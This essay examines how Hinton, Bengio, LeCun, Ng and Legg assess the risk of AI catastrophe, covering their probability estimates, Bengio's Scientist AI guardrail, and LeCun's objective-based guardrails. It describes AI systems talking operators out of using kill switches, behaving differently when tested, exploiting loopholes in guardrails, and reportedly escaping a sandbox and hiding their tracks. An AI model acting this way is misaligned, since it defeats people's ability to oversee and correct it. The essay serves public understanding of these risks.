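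Hinton disagrees with sceptics who doubt that the models know anything in the human sense because the models learn from text about a world they have never lived in. He told Rothman that people who call them "glorified autocomplete" haven't thought about what very good autocomplete requires. He argues that a system has to understand a question to predict the first word of a good answer. He has supported this with a puzzle he gave GPT-4, in which the rooms in his house are blue, white or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants all the rooms to be white in two years' time. GPT-4 told him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone.

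Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a specialist in computer vision, argue that understanding the world takes more than text. Hinton told Zhao that he partly agreed. He thinks that a system that can see and handle objects will learn about space much more efficiently, but that text alone would be enough in principle. His evidence is that a language model trained on the moves of a game builds up a model of the board without seeing one.

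Hinton's fear doesn't depend on his being right about backpropagation. A learning method worse than the brain's could still produce a system more intelligent than people if companies gave it enough data and electricity, and that system would be just as hard to control.

### His risk estimates

At first Hinton avoided giving a number. When CBS asked him in March 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he laughed and said somewhere between 0 and 100%, then added that such an outcome was "not inconceivable".

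Hinton explained his estimate more fully in 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, which tests AI systems. He said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. After taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew, he arrived at 10–20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, quotes only the figure of more than 50%, which is his estimate before allowing for other people's views.

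At the end of 2024, The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* presented Hinton's 10–20% estimate as an increase, although he had already given METR the same range. Later figures come from Fortune (2025), Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI warns software engineering jobs may shrink sharply by 2026*, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* and Puresource News, the weakest of the four sources.

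| Date | Outcome | Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI wipes out humanity | None given | Between 0 and 100% | CBS interview |
| 2024 | Existential threat | None given | Over 50% (own impression); 10–20% (allowing for others) | METR session; If Anyone Builds It for the first figure |
| December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | The Guardian |
| June 2025 | AI displaces and wipes out humans | None reported | 10–20% | Fortune |
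| Undated | Catastrophic outcomes | 20 years | 20% | Digital Watch |
| December 2025 | AI takes over the world | None reported | 10–20% | Storyboard18 |
| About June 2026 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | Puresource News |

Hinton could get from one figure to the other by taking a weighted average. If he gave his own estimate of 50% a quarter of the weight and the rest to colleagues whose estimates averaged 5%, the result would be about 16%. He hasn't described doing this calculation. He told METR that he is slightly depressive and thinks we "haven't got a clue", which makes 50% a good number, and that he lowers it because other people think they have some clue. But having no idea doesn't imply any particular probability. Someone with no idea whether AI will cause extinction, a lasting dictatorship or neither could just as well give each a third.

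The 30-year figures also help to separate danger from timing, because each is the chance that a sufficiently capable AI arrives within 30 years, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does. In 2015 Hinton expected such an AI no sooner than 2070, so the chance of its arriving within 30 years was close to zero, and so was the product. By 2024 he thought it would probably arrive well within 30 years. Even if he had always put the chance of disaster after its arrival at 15%, his 30-year estimate would have risen from almost nothing to nearly 15%.

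His timeline has shortened further, though by less than the headlines suggest. In April 2025 he told CBS that AI had developed even faster than he had expected. PPC Land gives his new range for superintelligence as 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance" of 10 or less, and calls this a significant acceleration. The upper end of the range did not move earlier, since it falls in 2044 and the 20 years he had allowed in March 2023 ended in 2043. The change was the "good chance" of superintelligence by 2035. Fortune reported the ten-year forecast as one about AGI, which is a lower bar. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that he said in June 2026 that much smarter beings will come soon.

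Disappointing evidence seems to have affected him less. He told Zhao that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was not nearly as big an advance as GPT-4. When he asked it whether Geoffrey Hinton had won the Nobel Prize, its answer was no. He objected, and it responded that he was confusing the Nobel with the Turing Award. But in the same interview he said superintelligence would arrive even sooner than he had expected, because so much more money and talent was going into AI.

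He also told Zhao that predicting AI is like driving in fog. If 100 yards of fog remove 99% of the light from the car in front, 200 yards remove 99.99%, so a driver sees clearly for a short distance and then hardly at all. Hinton thinks people can see a year or two ahead in AI and that ten years is "much too far". By that standard, a probability for the next 30 years can't be much more than a guess. He has since said that he gives numbers to tell people the risk is serious, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. In September 2026 he called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports.

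### The proposal of maternal instincts

In August 2025 Hinton began to argue that developers should give superintelligent AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby. He had used the example of a mother and baby at the Royal Society ten years earlier, but only as a rare exception to the rule that less intelligent beings don't control more intelligent ones. ZME Science records that he had also used it that way in the years between.

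Hinton thinks people will not be able to restrain a much cleverer system by force. A kill switch won't help, he told Zhao, because the AI will talk the person in charge of the switch out of using it. He therefore argues that developers should try to make an AI that doesn't want to take over, rather than one that can't. Such a system could rewrite its own code, but in his view it would keep its concern for people, just as most mothers would not choose to stop minding when their babies cry. If one of these systems did turn against people, others like it would have to stop it. He also thinks that governments, none of which wants AI to take over, could share methods for making AI benevolent without revealing how their most intelligent systems work.

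Hinton's proposal relies much less on human control than Russell's, in which a robot is unsure what its owner wants and lets her switch it off. Hinton's AI would look after people because it cares about them, and they would depend on it continuing to do so.

The weak point is that nobody knows how to build the instinct in. Evolution produced it over a very long time, through hormones, rewards and the survival of offspring, and Hinton gives no training method that would. His point about mothers who wouldn't turn off their instincts also applies to bad goals. If a capable system protects whatever it already cares about, a system with a slightly wrong idea of caring for people would protect that idea too. Developers would still have to get the goal right, which is the original alignment problem.

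The idea did make Hinton more hopeful in one respect. He told Zhao that for a while he couldn't see a good scenario, but now he thought he could. But he had described a different good scenario to METR in 2024, in which everyone has an executive assistant far cleverer than they are, and the assistant is content to work for a "very dumb CEO". In the interview with Zhao, he attributed that scenario to the leaders of technology companies and called it hopeless. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he had also speculated in 2023 that people might be able to keep AI caring more about them than about itself, "but maybe not".

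In December 2025 Hinton told CNN that he was more worried than before, because AI had become better at reasoning and at deceiving people. He repeated his 10–20% estimate of the risk.

### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Hinton said it was no longer worth training radiologists, because AI would be able to interpret medical images within five years. Hospitals still needed them in 2024, when the London Review of Books counted 470 radiologist vacancies on a single US job site and reported that Hinton had conceded he was wrong.

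Hinton was more accurate about the software than about radiologists' jobs. Of the 692 AI systems that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved for medical use by then, 531 (about 77%) were for radiology. The *London Review of Books* attributes his mistake to not appreciating how hard companies would find it to turn a technical success into a product in a heavily regulated market, or how a profession changes when software takes over some of its tasks.

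He made the opposite mistake about language at about the same time, expecting too little of AI. He told Zhao that if someone had asked him ten years earlier when an AI would answer any question at the level of a not very good expert, he would have said 30 years, but it took less than ten. He says his current ten-year predictions will probably be as bad as his old ones.

The radiology forecast is the better guide to his predictions about work, because employment also depends on employers, customers and regulators. In the CNN interview of December 2025, he said that AI could already replace people in call centres and would take over many other jobs in 2026. He said that within a few years it might complete software projects that take months, leaving work for very few software engineers.

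## Yoshua Bengio: from general concern to a new research programme

In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, read a book arguing that AI could escape human control. He understood the argument but carried on with his work for more than three years, then changed his mind within months of ChatGPT's release. He has since written and talked at length about why it took him so long.

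### Before ChatGPT

Bengio began his research career in the 1980s, hoping to find a few simple principles that explain intelligence, as the laws of physics explain the physical world. When companies took up deep learning in the 2010s, he started working on its social effects. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI for an international partnership of governments.

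His public statements from those years show concern, mostly about how people would use AI. *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a forum post, quotes a 2016 interview in which he said society ought to be talking about the risks of AI. For the foreseeable future, though, he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over. He thought recursive self-improvement bore little resemblance to real AI, which learned slowly from millions of examples. A doctoral student from his laboratory commented under the post that Bengio's view had already shifted.

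In March 2019, The New York Times reported in *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* that Bengio wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons. According to Gulf News's reprint of the article, he called the idea of a machine with human emotions turning on its creator "ridiculous" and said that people who imagine it are projecting their own psychology onto machines. This doesn't strictly contradict his later warnings, which don't require a machine to have emotions.

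In 2019, Bengio read a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible*. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says he followed the argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. He still thought AI research was good on balance and that extinction would become relevant only in the distant future.

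### The winter of 2022–23

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more struck by how well it worked. It had largely mastered language, which he hadn't expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data.

Bengio's own research added to his alarm. For over two years he had been working on a way to give neural networks deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call "system 2" thinking, as opposed to quick intuition. If scale alone had achieved so much, and a method like his might supply part of the rest, human-level AI could be close. Hinton's research had persuaded Hinton that digital networks might learn better than brains, and Bengio accepted his point about copies that share what they learn.

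The essay gives his old timeline for human-level AI as "decades to centuries" and his new one as 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, gives the old range as 20 to 100 years and calls the new one a 95% interval for superhuman intelligence. Bengio confirmed the ranges of 20–100 and 5–20 years that autumn in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. Both versions of the old range are recollections, but they fit the 2016 interview, in which he said people underestimated how much more science AI needed.

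Bengio's new range is too narrow given his own arguments. If the two tails are equal, a 95% interval implies a 2.5% chance that superhuman intelligence arrives after 2043. But he grants in the same FAQ that there may be a major obstacle nobody has seen, and that the work could take many more decades. By 2024 he was recommending that people stay open to both continued progress and a stall lasting decades, which fits that uncertainty better.

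Bengio took his public stand in spring 2023 by signing an open letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 31 May a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, and *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) put the word in a direct quotation. Bengio says he never made that statement to anyone, but he acknowledges telling the BBC that the situation is emotionally challenging for people who have built their identity around bringing something good to humanity.

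### From a possible machine to a probability

Bengio set out his reasoning in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* on 22 May 2023. He starts from two hypotheses. The first is that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence. The second is that a computer that learned as well as a person would overtake people, because it could read the whole internet and combine the experience of all its copies. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent system that does the same. It could do catastrophic harm if its goals did not strictly include human well-being.

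After discussing what could be built, Bengio describes several ways it might lead to catastrophe. The simplest is that someone causes one on purpose. Users found ways round ChatGPT's restrictions within a few months, and a single person who wanted to destroy humanity might be enough if the recipe were public and cheap to follow. A catastrophe might also be accidental. An AI told to fix climate change might design a virus to kill much of the population, because people are the main obstacle.

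Bengio compares such an AI system to a corporation. Society wants useful goods from companies but instructs them to maximise profit within the law, and some find it cheaper to pollute and pay the fine. Competition makes the problem worse by favouring AI systems with more autonomy.

A rogue system would still have to overcome people who might have powerful AI of their own. In the FAQ, Bengio gives that step its own probability. He asks readers to judge four statements, all of which assume that regulation doesn't change:

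- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: If A is true, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: Even if A and at least one of B and C happen, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

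The risk is then approximately P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. Bengio doesn't give his own values. Suppose a reader chooses 50% for A, 40% for B, 50% for C and 80% for D. The chance of B or C is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 7%. Catastrophe here includes severe damage to democracy and human rights, so the result isn't comparable with Hinton's estimates of extinction.

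Karnofsky objected in 2012 that a scenario with many conditions is less likely than it seems. Bengio's multiplication accounts for that, but because B and C are joined by "or", each additional route to a rogue system raises the total probability.

He also says that anyone unsure of the values should calculate the product for each plausible set and then average the products. Suppose one expert gives 90% to each of the three factors and another gives 10%. Their products are 72.9% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%. Averaging their answers first would give 50% for each factor and a product of only 12.5%. The first method gives a higher figure because it accounts for the fact that someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others.

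One of his claims about the formula holds only in some cases. He says that restricting access to superhuman AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the probability of catastrophe by almost as much. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it catastrophically. With a million users, the chance that at least one misuses it is about 63%. With 1,000 users it is 0.1%, so the claim is roughly right. But with 100 million users misuse is practically certain, and cutting the number to 100,000 still leaves a chance of nearly 10%.

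### Two objections and his replies

Bengio debated AI risk with LeCun many times, including at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he answers thirteen kinds of objection. One is that worrying about extinction is a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. Critics say the same reasoning could let any story about the end of the world justify any expense.

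Bengio's reply to the comparison with Pascal is that the probabilities aren't tiny and the losses needn't be infinite. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, which is finite but would justify a great deal of spending on prevention. This answers the comparison, but the 5% is based only on intuitions, as Bengio himself says, and many respondents may never have studied the question. His reply also doesn't settle which precautions are worthwhile. He has since said, most recently in an interview with 80,000 Hours, that even a 1% chance of extinction is unacceptable, but that rule doesn't help to choose among a ban, a licensing scheme and a research grant, which have very different drawbacks.

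Another objection is that if everyone had a powerful AI, the good AIs would defeat the bad ones because most people mean well. Bengio replies that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the AI will behave well, and that attackers may have the advantage. A rogue AI could develop a pathogen in secret and release it everywhere at once, while defenders were still looking for a treatment. Human armies seldom use such weapons because they might infect their own side, but that risk wouldn't deter an AI, which can't catch a disease.

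The point about pathogens is strong, but an AI that wanted to survive would need people to keep its power stations running. Bengio accepts this when he says that such an AI would have a reason to get rid of people once it could control robots. The danger from it would therefore come later than from an AI that didn't care about its own survival, perhaps because a person had told it to kill. Bengio does support using AI for defence. He told Obsolete that democracies should build defensive systems together under strict safety rules, but he objects to giving everyone the means of attack.

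### Why it took him so long

Bengio had heard warnings well before 2023. One of his master's students, David Krueger, was already very concerned about extinction from AI. Bengio told Obsolete that he hadn't paid much attention and that, like many people, he hadn't really wanted to look in uncomfortable places. His colleagues gave him little reason to look. He guessed that 0.1% of machine learning researchers used to pay attention to the question and that perhaps 5% did by late 2023. He shared the common view that human-level AI was far off and would bring large benefits long before it became dangerous.

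Bengio thinks he was slow to take AI risk seriously mainly because he wanted to feel good about his work. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, January 2026) quotes him calling this "motivated cognition", in which people don't let themselves have thoughts that threaten their idea of who they are. In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that money wasn't the reason. He had stayed at a university when Hinton and LeCun went to work for Google and Facebook, although he had also co-founded a software company.

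Thinking about his family changed this. In the 2023 essay, he mentions constantly thinking about the future of his grandson, then 20 months old. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), the summary of the April interview, he borrows the Buddhist idea that reason alone is usually too weak to overcome an emotion and needs the help of another emotion. For him, that other emotion was love for his children. He says he couldn't have lived with himself if he had simply carried on after ChatGPT.

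Researchers rarely describe their own motivated reasoning in such detail. Parts of Bengio's account are easy to believe because he names the book and the student, and the story doesn't flatter him. It is good evidence that he knew the arguments for years without acting on them, which is consistent with Field's experiment, where short texts had a small effect.

The evidence about what held Bengio back is weaker. He may simply have given the danger a low priority because he thought it was many decades away, then made it a higher priority when ChatGPT shortened his timeline. He told Obsolete something similar, saying that Russell's book had shown him that control was a hard problem, and that when his timeline changed it was like adding one and one. He was presumably as attached to his work in 2022 as in 2023, so that attachment can't explain why he changed when he did. It could explain why he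 never questioned his long timeline, but that timeline was ordinary, judging by the 2022 survey of AI researchers.

He may also judge his former self too harshly. In 2023 he wrote that he used to look the other way on misuse, but misuse was the danger he emphasised in 2016, and in 2019 he supported a ban on autonomous weapons.

Even a correct account of Bengio's motives wouldn't show that his new view is right. People can overestimate a danger because they love a grandchild, or underestimate it because they are proud of their work. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that sceptics also appeal to motives when they say worried people have read too much science fiction, and that he doesn't find this persuasive. Bengio agreed that he had to answer the arguments for doing nothing one by one. He said he had spent a while hoping for a reassuring answer, but nobody had given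 him one.

### AI that predicts without wanting anything

Bengio's later actions are better evidence of his sincerity than his description of his feelings. In November 2023 he agreed to lead what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science for governments. By 2024 it involved more than 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The job required him to present the range of expert opinion, including views he opposed.

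Bengio also stopped trying to make AI more capable and started looking for a way to make it safe. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that had raised about $35 million by the following spring. Goldman lists the Gates Foundation among its backers, along with Coefficient Giving (the new name of Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy) and the Future of Life Institute. LawZero's main project is "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand the world and make honest predictions without having goals of its own.

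Bengio thinks the usual training methods give AI systems goals nobody intended. A language model that learns to imitate people may pick up their wish to survive, and rewarding it for answers that people like can teach it to please or deceive them. Companies try to correct these faults, but he calls this a game of cat and mouse. He says advanced models already behave differently when they detect a test, though he concedes nobody can be sure the companies will fail.

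LawZero would use much the same text and the same kind of neural network, but label the text differently. Most sentences would carry a label meaning "someone said this". A much smaller number, such as proven theorems and scientific measurements, would carry a label meaning "this is true". The network would learn to explain why people made their claims and to assign each claim a probability of being true. For example, if many people say the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they share a false belief.

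How much a statement should change that probability depends on who made it. Suppose a company would call its product safe 95% of the time if it was safe, and 90% of the time if it wasn't. The announcement then has a Bayes factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion. An ordinary language model can generate what the company would say, but Bengio wants to be able to ask whether the product is safe.

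Bengio would first use the predictor as a guardrail. When an AI agent proposed an action, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the chance was too high. A clever agent might look for proposals that the predictor misjudged, so the predictor would also estimate how reliable its answer was and block the action if the answer was too unreliable. Later, Bengio wants to build an agent from the predictor itself, by asking it which action is likely to achieve a user's goal while meeting a safety goal.

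Karnofsky had proposed something similar in 2012 when he distinguished tools from agents, and part of Yudkowsky's reply still applies. An honest predictor can predict whether a plan will meet a safety goal, but someone has to specify that goal correctly. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* raises the related problem that a programmer can turn a system without goals into an agent by wrapping it in a simple program, as the Auto-GPT project had already done with ChatGPT.

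### More hopeful about machines, less about people

In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He recalled that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem. That must have been before he wrote the FAQ, because in it he was already "quite confident" that people could build safe superhuman systems without giving them agency.

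Bengio said his new hope came mostly from mathematics. He told 80,000 Hours in April that he had spent about eight months turning his intuitions into precise conditions under which an AI would be vanishingly unlikely to do harm of its own accord. He had not yet published the proof. The training method aims at an ideal predictor that weighs all the evidence correctly. Real neural networks only approximate such ideals, so an important question is how safe an approximation would be. LawZero planned to test this by training small models in both ways and comparing them.

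Goldman notes that few of the people who worry about catastrophic risk share Bengio's optimism. In a comment on the summary of the April interview, a reader called Linch argued that a system that only answers questions would lose to one that acts, in war and probably in business. Another reader, Michael Dickens, expected that many people would never ask the predictor whether their plans were safe and would just ask it how to build superintelligence. Bengio's plan for an agent partly addresses Linch's criticism, and he largely shares Dickens's concern about human behaviour.

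In the April interview he said that a small group using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship was now probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he could see a way to prevent the latter. This resembled his position in 2016, when he also feared people more than machines, but he now expected far more powerful machines, and much sooner. He gave no probability for either outcome, so it is unclear whether his overall estimate of the risk fell as he became more optimistic about the technical problem, or by how much.

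Bengio still hoped for a warning that would make governments act. *Yoshua Bengio*, Hampson's profile published when Bengio received a Canadian policy award in 2026, quotes him describing a "Goldilocks accident", large enough to wake people up but too small to do serious harm to infrastructure or institutions. After the break-in at Hugging Face that July, he told CBS News that he expected things could go wrong earlier than he had thought, and that LawZero had switched to goals it could reach sooner.

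## Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Shane Legg: three who did not move

Yann LeCun saw the same language models as Hinton and Bengio in 2023 but was not alarmed. He had worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s and was chief AI scientist at Meta, so he knew the people and the technology. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, had dismissed the danger years earlier and still doubted it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has been just as consistent in taking the danger seriously. In 2011 he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, and 15 years later he had barely changed his forecast of when it would match people.

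### LeCun's reasons for calm

LeCun told The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem". He said that asking for safe human-level AI now was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had invented them. In the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) writes that LeCun compared AI with jets again that October and called an AI takeover science fiction. He has also said that warnings serve the interests of AI companies, but his main argument is about machines and doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

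LeCun thinks intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He says people have that wish because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, as baboons and chimpanzees did, while orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. He also says the people who want to be leaders generally aren't the cleverest. He concludes that engineers could build machines that are both highly intelligent and subservient.

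Bengio gave The Hub the usual reply, known as instrumental convergence, that a machine without anything like an ape's instincts could still seek control as a means to almost any goal. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, pointed out that people have wiped out species by cutting down rainforest for money, with no particular wish to harm them. This argument shows that seeking control would often be useful to a machine, but not how likely a given training method is to produce one that seeks it.

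LeCun also believes that developers can build the right objectives into AI. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a machine with a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions. Another component gives each predicted result a penalty, which the paper calls a "cost", and the machine carries out the plan with the lowest total. Guardrails are extra penalties that the designers fix in advance. Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine and gets 1 penalty point for each minute it takes. The direct route through a crowded ward takes 4 minutes, but a guardrail adds 20 points for coming within a metre of a person, making the total 24. A back corridor takes 10 minutes and adds no other penalty, so the robot uses the corridor.

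In his 2024 essay, Bengio objects that developers can give a machine only an approximate description of what is unacceptable. If the machine can easily reach its goal within the rules, the approximation will do. If it can't, a powerful planner will look for gaps in the rules, as a company's lawyers do. The hospital robot, for example, might measure its distance from people with its cameras, in which case it could point them at the wall, cross the ward in 4 minutes and lose only 4 points. A designer who noticed this would rewrite the rule, but Bengio doubts that people could go through many rounds of correction with a machine much cleverer than they are. LeCun admitted to The Hub that nobody had built his solution, "so we don't know if it works", and a moment later said he had a solution and wasn't worried.

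LeCun expects progress to be gradual, leaving plenty of time for corrections. Early versions would be much less intelligent than people and would run in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, where engineers could switch them off. If the technology turned out to be too dangerous, people would stop, as they did with the nuclear-powered cars that some engineers seriously considered in the 1950s.

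Nuclear cars are a convenient example because no country feared a rival getting them first. Several countries did build nuclear weapons, which are far more dangerous. Bengio also questions the pace, because once one AI system matches the best AI researchers, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. He thinks the step from human-level AI to something far beyond it might then take months. Sandboxes can fail too. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of a testing environment, and that many of them tried to cover their tracks. But people did find out and investigate, which is how LeCun expects engineering to work.

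His remaining claim is that large language models won't lead to human-level AI. He means autoregressive models, which write text one small piece at a time and choose each piece based on what came before. In talks in 2023 he argued that errors must therefore build up. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n pieces stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of staying on course, and one of 5,000 pieces less than 1%.

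The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Reasoning models, which appeared the following year, often do recover, and they do better on hard problems by writing more. A language model can also be one part of a larger system. Bengio suggested in 2024 that the missing breakthrough might be a way to combine GPT-4's knowledge with AlphaGo's planning ability.

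LeCun told The Hub that language models are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence. He bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that could plan and were easier to control.

### The Munk Debate

LeCun gave that interview before a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The motion, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark, who had helped lead that spring's call for a pause in AI development, spoke in favour. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against.

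LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about a lot. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future and that people would make it safe, while Mitchell thought it was too far off to be worth taking seriously, partly because much of what people learn from living in the world never gets into text. She also thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. She told The Hub that the press exaggerated what the models could do. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker and lied to him to get past a test meant to keep out bots. Mitchell said that a person had suggested using a hired worker and had typed everything in, and that the model couldn't reach the web.

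*Munk debate on AI*, a 2025 forum post, quotes Tegmark as saying "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk negligible. Bengio remarked that LeCun kept proposing solutions to the safety problem, so he must think there was a problem to fix. LeCun and Bengio were partly talking about different things. LeCun's forecast assumed that engineers would do the work of making AI safe, just as the chance that a new bridge will fall down is negligible because engineers take the possibility seriously. Bengio wanted to make sure that somebody did that work.

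The confusion over figures continued afterwards. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* (von Wendt, 2023), a forum post by a supporter of the motion, first gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10–50%. Bengio corrected this in the comments, explaining that the figure was for the probability of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

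Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. The first published result was 61% to 39%, which the organisers later corrected to 64% to 36%. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won because the winner is the side that gains votes. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, puts their gain at 4% rather than 3%, probably because of rounding.

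Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the totals show only a net shift of three points. They would have moved by the same amount if 13% had switched to LeCun's side and 10% to Bengio's. Von Wendt notes that the number of people who answered the email is also unknown. With 300 replies, chance alone could easily have shifted the result by five points. The vote therefore can't show which side argued better. At most it suggests that the debate left the balance of opinion about the same, among people who had nearly all said they were open to persuasion.

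### Did LeCun's timeline shorten?

Tegmark told The Hub that LeCun had "shortened his timelines a bit", but added that LeCun should speak for himself. Bengio counted LeCun among the experts who thought AI smarter than people could come in just a few years. LeCun himself has been less definite. In an October 2024 talk, he said it would take years, if not a decade, to get the necessary parts of human-level AI working. That estimate overlaps with Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years. LeCun made no equally specific earlier forecast to compare it with, so Tegmark's remark is only weak evidence of an update.

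LeCun's overall risk estimate could have stayed tiny even if his timeline did shorten, because he thinks disaster is very unlikely no matter when human-level AI arrives. In the debate, he compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million.

LeCun may have meant the comparison loosely, because his arguments can't easily support a number that small. Three of his claims describe protections: machines won't want to dominate, guardrails will hold, and people will correct mistakes in time. Suppose he is 95% sure of each, the three are independent, and a disaster happens whenever all three are wrong. The risk is then 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. To reach 1 in 100 million, he would have to be about 99.8% sure of each. The claims are probably not independent either, since a system that can find gaps in its guardrails may also be able to hide its faults from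 the engineers meant to correct them.

### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mars may become overpopulated one day, he argued, but people can't do anything useful about that before they have landed there.

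Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that AI research was more like a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they arrived. Bengio answers that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place and nobody knows when human-level AI will come, so governments that wait for a date could start too late.

In June 2023 Ng said publicly that he couldn't see how AI would cause human extinction, and he asked people who could to explain it to him. He discussed the subject with Hinton, and they published two points of agreement. They agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had done on global warming, and that AI models understand the world. The second point was one of the reasons for Hinton's alarm, which Ng still did not share.

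That December he described a test in which he gave GPT-4 a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and told it that people were the main cause. However he worded the request, GPT-4 never used the command and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign. This is some evidence against the fear that an AI will take a goal too literally, but much weaker evidence about later systems, which may behave differently when they detect a test.

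Ng reached much the same conclusion in 2023 as in 2015, but he relied less on the danger being far away and more on the lack of a believable path to extinction. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2026, told NDTV that Ng's Mars remark showed why people shouldn't trust someone's judgement of AI risk just because that person is famous. But Ng had made the remark 11 years earlier, so it is a poor guide to his later reasons.

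### Legg's forecast for 2028

On 31 December 2011 Legg wrote on his blog that he had decided "once again" to leave his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged. In an interview that year he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster interfered. He also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, one that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, which could play games, describe pictures, chat and control a robot arm, came fairly close to this in 2022, more than two years later than he had predicted.

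In the same 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. He put the chance that badly made AI would lead to human extinction within about a year of reaching human level at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought the study of these risks needed much more money, but feared that governments and companies might panic and start an arms race once mainstream researchers became worried.

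Legg agreed with part of LeCun's turbojet argument. He said safety research had "a chicken and egg issue", because it would be hard to make something safe before understanding how it worked. LeCun concludes from this that engineers will deal with safety when the time comes. Legg thought they might not manage it. He also didn't know whether a human-level machine would improve itself very fast or hardly at all.

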